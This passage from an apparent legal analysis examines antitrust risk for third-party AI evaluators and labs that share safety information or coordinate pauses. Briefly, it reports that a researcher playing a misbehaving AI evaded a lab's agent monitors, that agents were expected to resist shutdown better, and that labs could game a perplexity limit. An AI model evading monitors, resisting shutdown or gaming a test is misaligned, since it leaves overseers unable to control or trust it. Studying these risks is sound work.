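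A third lab prevents this. B knows only that A and C scored 3 × 60 − 70 = 110 between them. Both could have scored 55, or one could have scored 100 and the other 10, but B still learns that neither scored below 10. With a fourth lab, the other three scored 4 × 60 − 70 = 170 between them, and any one of them could have scored anything from 0 to 100.

But a lab can combine the mean with other facts to work out a rival's score. If there are three labs and C publishes its score of 65 in a system card, B can subtract 65 from 110, the total for A and C, and learn that A scored 45. Labs often publish test results in system cards, so an evaluator would need to check what is already public before it releases an average.

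Subtraction can also reveal one lab's score when an evaluator publishes repeated reports. Suppose four labs average 60 in the spring, then one leaves and the remaining three average 62 in the autumn. If those three labs' scores have not changed, the lab that left had scored 4 × 60 − 3 × 62 = 54. In practice the labs would have new models by then, so the estimate would be rough. METR tentatively plans another assessment for late 2026.

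The 25% cap deals with averages that one lab dominates. If A's score has 70% of the weight in a mean of 60, anyone can work out that it lies between about 43 and 86, even without a score of their own. At a weight of 25%, the mean alone doesn't rule out any score for A.

A statement that is true of every lab gives none of them anonymity, however many took part. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the most capable model at each of the four companies could not carry out long chains of serial reasoning without its chain of thought. Each company could therefore learn something about the design of its three rivals' best internal models. This would have been useful to a lab deciding whether to build a model that reasons without readable text. The public needed to know it too, because people can monitor a model's reasoning only if they can read it. A court would probably find it hard to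 object to METR publishing the fact, but it might object if METR had told only the four companies.

### Advice to B that draws on work at A

Suppose the evaluator finds a weakness in the software lab A uses to monitor its AI agents, then advises lab B to fix the same weakness. Whether this is a problem depends first on whether what the evaluator learned from A is still secret.

METR learned a lesson of this kind inside Anthropic. A METR researcher playing a misbehaving AI disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR published this finding, so any evaluator can now advise any lab to monitor its agents' notes.

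If the lesson is still secret and A has not agreed to share it, the evaluator has probably broken its contract with A. There is no rim, because A and B have no agreement with each other. Section 1 becomes relevant if A and B both know that the evaluator carries lessons between them and keep confiding in it. A court could then find an agreement to exchange information, and A, B and the evaluator could all be liable. C could be liable only if it had joined the agreement.

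The harm depends on what B learns. A security fix improves B's product without harming its customers. An efficient training method would also help B, though regular sharing might discourage labs from inventing such methods. The most harmful advice may reveal no technique. An evaluator trying to be helpful might tell B that its eight weeks of safety testing are unusual because A takes three. B may then cut its testing to match, which would give its customers a less safe product and put less pressure on A to improve.

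In ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Singh argues that technical sharing can itself violate Section 1. The article concerns Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave more than 40 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, exclusive early access to its Mythos model to find and fix security flaws. Members were also to share sensitive information and best practices. Singh fears that this could align their market behaviour and disadvantage outsiders.

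The point about outsiders is the stronger one, because Google could secure its browser with Mythos while smaller competitors could not. The claim that sharing security fixes would weaken competition among the members needs more evidence, since Singh does not identify any effect on their prices or output. An evaluator that gave security lessons only to its paying clients would invite a similar complaint from other labs. It could answer that complaint by publishing the lessons once the affected lab had fixed the flaw.

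### Telling B when A will release

News that A will release a model in June is more dangerous to share, because B does not need it to make anything safer and can use it to plan its own launch and prices.

Suppose B has five million subscribers who pay $30 a month, and it plans to cut the price to $20 in April because it expects A's new model that month. The evaluator tells B that A has postponed the model until June. B keeps the old price for two more months, so its subscribers pay $100 million more than they would have. But if A's model had been coming sooner than B expected, a tip might have made B cut its price earlier.

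Whether anyone violated Section 1 depends on why the evaluator disclosed the date. If an employee disclosed it by accident, A and B have no agreement, so B's subscribers probably have no federal antitrust claim.

If A asked the evaluator to pass on the date in the hope that B would hold its price, and B understood this and did so, a court could infer a rim. Its reasoning would be much like that in *Interstate Circuit*, where the distributors accepted an invitation they knew their rivals had also received. An agreement to hold prices would fall under the per se rule. A, B and the evaluator could each be liable for the subscribers' whole loss, trebled to $300 million.

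If A's message invited B to collude, the Federal Trade Commission could use its own statute against A even if B ignored the invitation. In 2010 it brought such a case against U-Haul over an invitation to Budget, a competitor in truck rental, to raise prices, and U-Haul settled.

The evaluator might also routinely tell all three labs each other's launch dates. If the labs know this and keep supplying their own dates, a plaintiff could call it an agreement to exchange future plans. The old health care policy described exchanges of future prices as very likely to be anticompetitive. A launch date is not a price, so a court would probably want proof of the exchange's effects, but the subscribers' extra $100 million shows how a launch date could affect prices.

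### How much risk remains

There is a fairly good case that the risk is low for an evaluator that only writes reports. Each lab has its own reason to seek a test, and the White House accord and the EU code give signatories another. Publishing the reports gives customers the same information that competitors get. METR also has little to gain from collusion. METR says it uses the labs' free tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, but it would not receive more tokens because a lab had raised its prices.

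In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about labs that agree to slow down. One expert suggested that a standard-setting organisation could handle safety concerns under existing law. An agreement to slow down is a much harder case than an evaluator that publishes its findings.

On the other hand, there are so few labs that even a careful summary can reveal something about each of them. The data also have to be recent, which makes them more useful to a rival. METR expected that within months AI agents would become substantially better at resisting attempts to shut them down, so a report delayed until its data were out of date would have been less useful as a warning.

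Release dates are the most serious problem, because an evaluator needs them to plan its work and can pass them to a rival lab in one sentence. Reports rarely need to include them. The arguments for low risk are therefore stronger for published reports than for what the evaluator's staff say in meetings, where customers learn nothing and there may be no record.

Official guidance would help, but in July the agencies were still revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In the meantime, an evaluator could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The old health care policy promised an answer within 90 days of receiving the necessary information. Singh notes that the department used the process for medical suppliers during the pandemic. Waiting for a letter makes more sense for an evaluator that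 will use the same procedure every year than for one with an urgent warning.

### The tests OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other

Labs can also test each other's models without a third-party evaluator, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and both relaxed some of their models' safeguards so that the tests could run. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public interface and published its results on 27 August (OpenAI, 2025).

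Some of the results were unflattering to Anthropic and others to OpenAI. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in some tests of whether a model makes things up. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more false answers. The Claude models were slightly better at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but generally worse at resisting attempts to bypass their safeguards. OpenAI warned that it knew its own models better and that the comparisons were not exact.

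The two labs agreed directly with each other, so a plaintiff would not have to prove a rim. But they exchanged little secret information. Either lab could have bought access to the other's models and run most of the tests itself, and customers could read the results. OpenAI's account of the exercise does not list GPT-5, which it launched that August, among the models tested.

*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that the labs may have left out unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators. That is possible, but ordinary rivalry would explain the omission just as well. *OpenAI and Anthropic team up for joint AI safety study* (Gülen, 2025) reports that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access over alleged misuse, and two companies in that position would probably not want to show each other their unreleased models.

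An evaluator can test unreleased models for both labs without showing either lab the other's model. The evaluator then has access to far more sensitive information than the two labs exchanged, but the labs don't need to make any agreement with each other. For unreleased models, the safest arrangement is therefore usually for each lab to sign a separate contract with an evaluator that doesn't share one lab's results with the other.

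Labs that prefer to work together directly may be able to use the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Felstead explains that the Act guarantees that courts will judge qualifying research ventures under the rule of reason, and that it can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. The Act defines joint ventures to include testing prototypes and exchanging research information, so a formal programme of joint safety tests might qualify.

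### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum offers labs a third route. Its six members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an agreement in March 2025 to share certain information about AI risks. The companies' experts and lawyers had spent the previous year working out its scope, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. A plaintiff would already have a signed agreement among competitors, and could concentrate on whether it did any harm.

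The members wrote limits into the agreement to reduce that danger. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), they may share three kinds of information:

- flaws in models, such as ways to get around their safeguards
- threats, such as people trying to steal or manipulate a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons

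The agreement also allows members to use the information for only nine purposes, all related to safety or security, such as improving safeguards or designing tests. A member that learned of a flaw in a rival's model could check its own model for the same flaw but could not mention the rival's flaw in a sales presentation.

Information about dangerous capabilities is the hardest kind to share without affecting competition. If Anthropic warned the others that an unreleased model could break into computer networks, it would also reveal that it had a strong programming model on the way. An evaluator could give the same warning without naming the lab or disclosing that the model existed, though with six members the others might guess. Information about flaws and threats is easier to share, since knowing a method of attack can help a rival's security team without revealing anything about the victim's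 plans.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, by February 2026 its members had shared security vulnerabilities and collections of prompts that get around safeguards. The Forum says this exchange has made members' models more secure, but it has published few details that would let outsiders judge by how much. It plans to try sharing with other frontier AI companies. That would partly answer Singh's objection to Project Glasswing, since SpaceXAI and smaller developers are not Forum members.

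In April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to help detect Chinese companies that copy their models, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Just Security quotes testimony that the members had cautiously discussed how to identify the copying, but not how to counter it. The distinction matters legally because if one lab tells the others which accounts look suspicious, each can still decide for itself whether to close them. If the labs agree that all of them will refuse to serve a customer, they have jointly decided whom to sell to, and an evaluator that arranged the agreement could also be liable.

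Labs also talk outside formal programmes. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. If any of those talks took place outside the Forum, its restrictions would not have applied, and the companies would have needed their own rules.

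## Applying the law to an evaluator that polices a shared limit

An evaluator that only reports its results leaves each lab to decide how to respond. Some researchers and company leaders want labs to promise to stop work when a test shows that a model is too dangerous. An evaluator that already works for most of the labs would be an obvious choice to run the tests and tell them when to stop, but that job carries far more legal risk than writing reports.

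### The mutual auditor

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, who study AI governance, proposed a scheme with five steps, which Felstead summarises:

1. Someone tests the most capable models for dangerous abilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, holds back similar models and publishes no related research.
3. The other labs learn of the failure and hold back their own similar models and research.
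4. Researchers investigate the dangerous ability and put precautions in place.
5. The labs resume work only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett described four ways to make a lab stop: public pressure, a contract among the labs, separate contracts with an auditor they all share, or a law. Only the shared auditor, which they call a mutual auditor, resembles a hub. It tests every frontier model its clients develop. Each lab promises to pause certain research and development if its own model fails or if the auditor reports that another developer's model has failed.

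Suppose labs A, B and C sign up, and the auditor finds that B's new model can break into company networks without help. B has to stop work on it. The auditor then notifies A and C, which have to stop work on similar models even if their own have passed every test. The labs have signed nothing with each other and may never have discussed the scheme.

### Would a court find a rim?

The contracts would give a plaintiff much of the evidence that the government had to piece together from letters, testimony and phone records in the three leading cases.

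| Evidence of a rim | Leading cases | Mutual auditor |
|---|---|---|
| What the hub told each spoke about the others | Interstate's letter named all eight distributors; Apple reported how many publishers had signed | Each lab knows the auditor tests its rivals, and hears when one fails |
| Promises that depended on rivals | At least seven toy makers joined on condition that others did | Each lab promises to stop when a rival's model fails |
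| Loss from acting alone | Sales, or a powerful retailer's goodwill | Customers who move to labs that carry on |
| Change from earlier practice | New contract terms, or an end to ordinary sales to the clubs | Labs give up part of their control over what they develop and release |
| Contact among the spokes | None proved in *Interstate Circuit*; 34 calls in three days in the Apple case | None needed, because the auditor sends the notices |
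| Checking that others comply | Toys R Us passed on complaints | The auditor's tests, and perhaps inspections during a pause |

The promises are the most damaging part. An executive's testimony about carrying the message "I'll stop if they stop" helped reveal Toys R Us's role. Here the plaintiff could read a similar condition in each contract.

A lab has good reasons of its own to get its model tested and to hold it back if it fails. It may also want to know that a rival's model failed, since its own might have the same fault. But it could then retest its own model without having promised in advance to stop releasing models. Suppose A would lose $300 million from a two-month pause if C kept releasing models, but only $50 million if everyone paused. A would be much more willing to promise if it expected C to do the same. Penguin was in a similar position when it refused to sign with Apple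 unless other publishers did too.

Statements by the labs could support this reading. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes an essay in which Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Anthropic also warned that a lab that paused alone would only change who was in front. Both remarks are sensible, but they suggest that a pause would be against a lab's interest unless its rivals joined in. Felstead points out that commitment, notice, verification and penalties for defectors make a pause more likely to work but also help to prove an agreement.

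The labs would probably fail if they argued that each had made promises only to the auditor, just as each PC maker had made promises only to Microsoft. The PC makers' licences did not require one company to stop selling because of something that happened at another. The labs would also know that their contracts were part of a larger arrangement, which was enough for the Supreme Court in *Masonite*. Publishing the contracts might help show good faith, but the agreement would still exist.

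### The argument for the rule of reason

If a court found a rim, it would have to decide whether to condemn the scheme automatically under the per se rule. Courts usually apply that rule to agreements that limit output, and a joint pause limits what the labs develop and sell. Felstead thinks an independent auditor using objective tests with no room for discretion could help the labs towards a "colourable" argument for the rule of reason, one plausible enough for a court to consider.

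The argument relies on *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). The NCAA, which runs American college sports, had limited how many football games colleges could show on television. The Supreme Court did not apply the per se rule, because teams cannot offer a league unless they agree on some rules. It still struck the limits down under the rule of reason, because they restricted output and the NCAA had not shown that it needed them.

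AI models don't need this kind of cooperation, since labs already develop and sell them without a joint pause. In 1978 the Court rejected the engineers' argument that competition was dangerous, and a lab would be making a similar argument if it said that nobody can offer a safe model while everyone is racing. Felstead accepts that courts might reject this argument too, though they might be more lenient towards a monitored pause if the danger was catastrophic and fell mostly on people who weren't customers.

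Felstead also cites *NCAA* for the idea that courts may avoid the per se rule when they have little experience of an arrangement. The case is poor authority for this, because the Court said its decision did not rest on a lack of experience or on the association's non-profit status. *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979) helps the labs more. There the Court declined to apply the per se rule to a licence that covered the work of thousands of competing composers at one price, partly because no composer could have offered such a licence alone.

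However, a court's inexperience with an industry is a weaker reason to avoid the per se rule than its inexperience with a type of agreement. In *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), doctors who had agreed on maximum fees argued that courts knew too little about health care to apply the rule. The Supreme Court applied it anyway, and said the rule did not need to be justified again for each new industry.

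The labs' best argument probably comes from *Allied Tube*, a case about plastic conduit. The Court accepted that private safety standards can help competition if experts set them on the merits and the procedures prevent companies with a stake in the result from biasing them. An auditor that applies the same published tests to everyone fits that description fairly well. But the argument supports a common test much better than it supports a duty on A and C to stop because B failed. A plaintiff would ask why customers could not benefit from the test without that duty.

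Felstead suggests that the auditor might count as a standards development organisation under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The Act guarantees that such an organisation's work on standards is judged under the rule of reason, but its definition of the organisation excludes the companies that take part. The auditor might therefore escape the per se rule while the labs did not. The Act's protection for joint research ventures would not help much either, because it excludes agreements that restrict how a member markets or supplies its products. Felstead proposes that Congress add a narrow exception for temporary, reviewable pauses tied to a specific risk.

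Authorities have brought cases against carmakers over agreements to hold back technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the four big American carmakers and their trade association of agreeing to delay pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete by cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the agreement.

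Unlike the carmakers, who held back technology that would have reduced harm, the labs would be holding back technology that might cause it. Most people would see a moral difference, but a court applying the per se rule could not consider it. Under the rule of reason, a court could consider it only to the extent that the labs showed a benefit to competition.

A lab's lawyers might advise against signing even if they expected to win in court. Felstead points out that a lawsuit could take years and that state attorneys general don't have to follow federal policy.

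### The class action of September 2026

The first lawsuit over an alleged slowdown came before labs had signed a contract. AI users in Florida and California filed it, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Claims Journal's *Lawsuit* (2026) reports that they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The four named plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies agreed to slow their progress together, which would make the subscriptions less valuable.

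The plaintiffs rely mainly on the events of 12 September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that day urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed within hours. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several labs called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development and acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

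The plaintiffs object to what they call a "shortcut", in which the companies replace individual responsibility with collective restraint. They accept that a lab may slow down on its own for safety, and they don't object to labs asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

News reports of the complaint mention no evaluator or other intermediary. The plaintiffs allege that the chief executives agreed directly, in public, so they don't need a hub. Their best precedent is still *Interstate Circuit*, where competitors broke the law by accepting an invitation they knew had gone to the others. The July statement also helps them, because it suggests that it would be against a lab's interest to slow down alone.

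It is much less clear what the companies accepted. The film distributors accepted two specific conditions, whereas the news reports of the essay and the replies mention no agreed date, limit or test. Amodei wrote that the government would need to grant a waiver for certain safety conversations, which suggests he thought the important discussions had not happened yet. Altman's reply that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption is more useful to the plaintiffs, although he was talking about giving people confidence in safety and did not promise a delay.

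Proving harm may also be difficult. METR found in October that Anthropic's progress had sped up, which is hard to reconcile with a slowdown that had already begun. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), so it had a reason independent of its rivals.

No court seems to have ruled on the complaint by early December 2026. In a separate case, a California federal judge threw out an antitrust claim by ChatGPT users who said Microsoft had forced OpenAI to use only its cloud computing, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. We can infer little about the slowdown case from that decision, because the users challenged a deal between a supplier and its customer.

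If the four companies in the slowdown case later hired an evaluator to enforce a common limit, the plaintiffs could ask to amend their complaint and present the new contracts as the missing terms of the September agreement.

### The limits that OpenAI's leaders proposed

A more specific proposal followed on 30 November. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

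They suggested a measure that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It is called perplexity, and it shows how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word). If the model gave the words that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is:

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

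If a model gives the words of a four-word text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, these multiply to 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. The model did as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit would presumably be a perplexity that no lab could go below without approved safeguards.

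Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought using it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error.

Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a lab that had reached the limit could keep improving its model that way. Labs normally want a low perplexity, but a limit would give them a reason to want a high one. A lab might then game the test by training its model to predict the test material badly while leaving its other abilities intact.

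The choice of measure therefore matters commercially. A perplexity limit would hurt a lab that depends on ever larger text training runs more than a lab that is good at reinforcement learning. If the labs chose the measure together, a lab that lost out could claim that its competitors had rigged it.

Kaplan's objections are some evidence that the two companies had not yet agreed on anything. Publishing Anthropic's figures also gave them to customers and rivals at the same time. Discussing how to measure capability carries fairly little risk. But an agreement not to exceed a particular level of capability would restrain what the labs make and raise the same problems as the mutual auditor's pause.

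### What the measuring body would have to tell the labs

Labs that reported their own perplexity would have an incentive to cheat, and their competitors would have little reason to believe them. An outside body would probably have to run the tests on text the labs had never seen. It would need the probability each model gave to every word, and possibly a copy of each model from before its final stages of training, because those stages can change how well a model predicts ordinary text. The body would learn roughly how the labs' unreleased models ranked.

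The evaluator could tell each lab only its own score and whether it may continue, without passing on the ranking. However, a lab will not trust a shared limit for long unless it hears that the others are keeping to it, so the evaluator would also have to confirm from time to time that everyone was complying.

Even an announcement that all the labs are within the limit could be valuable to a competitor. Suppose the limit is a minimum perplexity of 5, and lab A's best model scores 5.1. From the announcement, A learns that no rival has a score below 5, so none is more than slightly ahead of it on this measure. A could then put off an expensive training run that it would have started if it had feared falling behind.

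The mutual auditor has the same problem when it sends no notices. If it must report every failure, a lab that hears nothing all spring can infer that no rival model has failed a test since the winter. Labs learn more when they receive a notice, because they then know that a competitor has a model strong enough to fail. If the auditor has only three clients, each recipient knows the model belongs to one of two rivals, even if the notice omits the name.

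The body could publish each notice to everyone at once and leave out scores, release dates and the reason a lab had asked for a test. It should also refuse to answer one lab's questions about another. These steps would help against a claim about exchanging information, but not against a claim about the agreement to stop.

The body would also need the power to decide when a lab's safeguards were good enough for the lab to exceed the limit. That decision could delay a model worth billions of dollars, and it would depend much more on judgement than a perplexity score does. If other labs sat on the committee making the decision, they would be deciding when a competitor could launch.

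### Radiant Burners and Hydrolevel

American courts have dealt with this kind of power before. *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961) concerned a small company that made a ceramic gas burner for heating buildings. The American Gas Association, whose members included gas suppliers and makers of competing burners, ran laboratories that tested appliances and gave some a seal of approval. It twice denied Radiant the seal. Two gas companies and other members then refused to supply gas for the burner, which made it almost impossible to sell.

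Radiant alleged that the tests were not objective, that its competitors had influenced them, and that its burner was safer and more efficient than some the association had approved. Two courts dismissed the complaint because Radiant had not shown that the public suffered. The Supreme Court disagreed and held that a joint refusal to supply gas was unlawful in itself, even if the only victim was one small business. The Court was ruling only on the complaint, so it did not decide whether the tests were fair.

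The refusal to supply gas was at least as important as the missing seal. Without that refusal, Radiant could have tried to persuade customers to buy an unapproved burner. An evaluator that publishes a pass mark and lets customers use it as they like faces much less legal risk than one whose clients have agreed to block any model that fails.

For AI, computing power is the equivalent of gas. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop models and also rent computers to other developers. If they agreed with the other labs to host only models with a certain evaluator's mark, and lab D's model failed the evaluation, D could make much the same claim as Radiant. It could also sue the evaluator if the evaluator had knowingly taken part. A cloud company that decided on its own not to host models that failed would have made no agreement with its rivals.

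A court today might not condemn the refusal automatically. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court suggested that the per se rule applies to a boycott mainly when the companies involved have market power or control something their rival needs to compete. The big cloud companies might well meet that condition. They could argue that the mark protected their customers, but that argument would be weak if D could show that its competitors had helped set the test.

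*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) shows that a testing body can be liable even when its leaders have done nothing wrong. The society was a non-profit, and most American states had adopted its boiler safety code. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for devices that shut off a boiler when its water runs low. Hydrolevel, a small competitor, sold a version that waited briefly before shutting off the boiler, and in 1971 it won over an important customer.

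A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the society's committee on heating boilers. He and the committee's chairman helped draft a letter to the society about whether the code allowed a delay. The society's staff passed the letter to the chairman, who wrote the reply himself and suggested that a delay could be dangerous. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then used the reply to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product was unsafe.

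The society had not approved the plan and gained nothing from it. The Supreme Court nevertheless held it liable by six votes to three, because the volunteers had acted with its apparent authority. Customers believed the letter because it came from the society. The Court thought that liability would encourage such bodies to stop people from misusing their reputation. It also held that the society's non-profit status did not exempt it from treble damages.

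An evaluator that only published test scores would face some of this risk, but setting a pass mark would greatly increase it. For example, lab D might train its models in an unusual way, and the evaluator's rules might not make clear whether such a model can pass. A researcher on loan from lab A could then write an official interpretation that rules it out, and A's sales team could show it to D's customers. D could sue the evaluator even if the evaluator's directors had never seen the interpretation.

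Hydrolevel's case also shows that nobody with ties to a competing lab should write or interpret the rules, and that more than one person should approve any ruling that could keep a model off the market. The evaluator should publish its reasons and let the affected lab appeal to people who had no part in the decision. Finding enough people without such ties will be hard, because many who understand the tests work for labs, used to, or hope to.

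### Designs with less legal risk

Other designs keep some of the benefits of a shared limit. Each lacks something a plaintiff would have to prove, but gives up some safety.

| Design | What it removes | Cost in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual auditor | Only the need for labs to deal with each other directly | The lowest, if every important lab joins and complies |
| Each lab sets its own threshold | The agreement among the labs | A lab that stops may lose business while others carry on |
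| The evaluator publishes results to everyone | The shared promise to stop, and much of the harm from private exchanges | Nobody has to stop, and details could help attackers |
| The law imposes a pause | The agreement, because each lab is obeying a command | Slow to pass and update, and may not bind foreign labs |

If each lab sets its own threshold, the evaluator tests each lab's model against that lab's threshold and tells only that lab the result. One lab can stop at a level that another thinks is too cautious, and neither has promised the other anything. Felstead thinks truly voluntary pauses raise little concern, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement.

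Safety could suffer greatly. Felstead recalls that in 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group that works on existential risks, asked all labs to pause for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused. A lab could also relax its own threshold when it began to fall behind, and its evaluator would have no right to object.

Publishing the results gives the labs some of the information a mutual auditor would have given them, without obliging them to act on it. Regulators and customers could pressure a lab that carried on after failing a test. The evaluator would have to withhold anything that could help someone misuse the model, but it could still publish the result and the type of danger.

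A lab may decide in advance how it will respond to other labs' results, but it should word that policy carefully. "We will hold back any model like one that has failed this test" responds to evidence of danger, and a lab could have reason to follow it whatever its rivals do. "We will pause if our competitors pause" is closer to inviting those competitors to agree. If three competitors publish that sentence in the same week, a court may conclude that they have agreed.

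In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does. Felstead argues that OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but would presumably need the competitor's consent to assist it. If the two then limited what they released, they might have made an agreement in restraint of trade.

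A law that required every lab to stop at a certain level would remove most of the antitrust problem while keeping the duty that makes a mutual auditor useful. An evaluator could still run the tests and notify the labs. The labs would need to avoid adding private agreements, such as one to wait an extra month after the regulator let them resume.

Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. An exemption for private agreements may be no easier to get. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to one, according to Claims Journal. An American law would also fall short of what Anthropic called a meaningful pause, which would involve well-resourced labs in several countries. The labs could not fix this by signing a private agreement with foreign competitors, because Section 1 also covers agreements that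 restrain trade with other nations.

Until such a law exists, an evaluator can offer labs the same tests, publish the results, and let each lab write its own rule about when to stop. It should be very reluctant to sign a contract that requires one lab to stop because another has failed.
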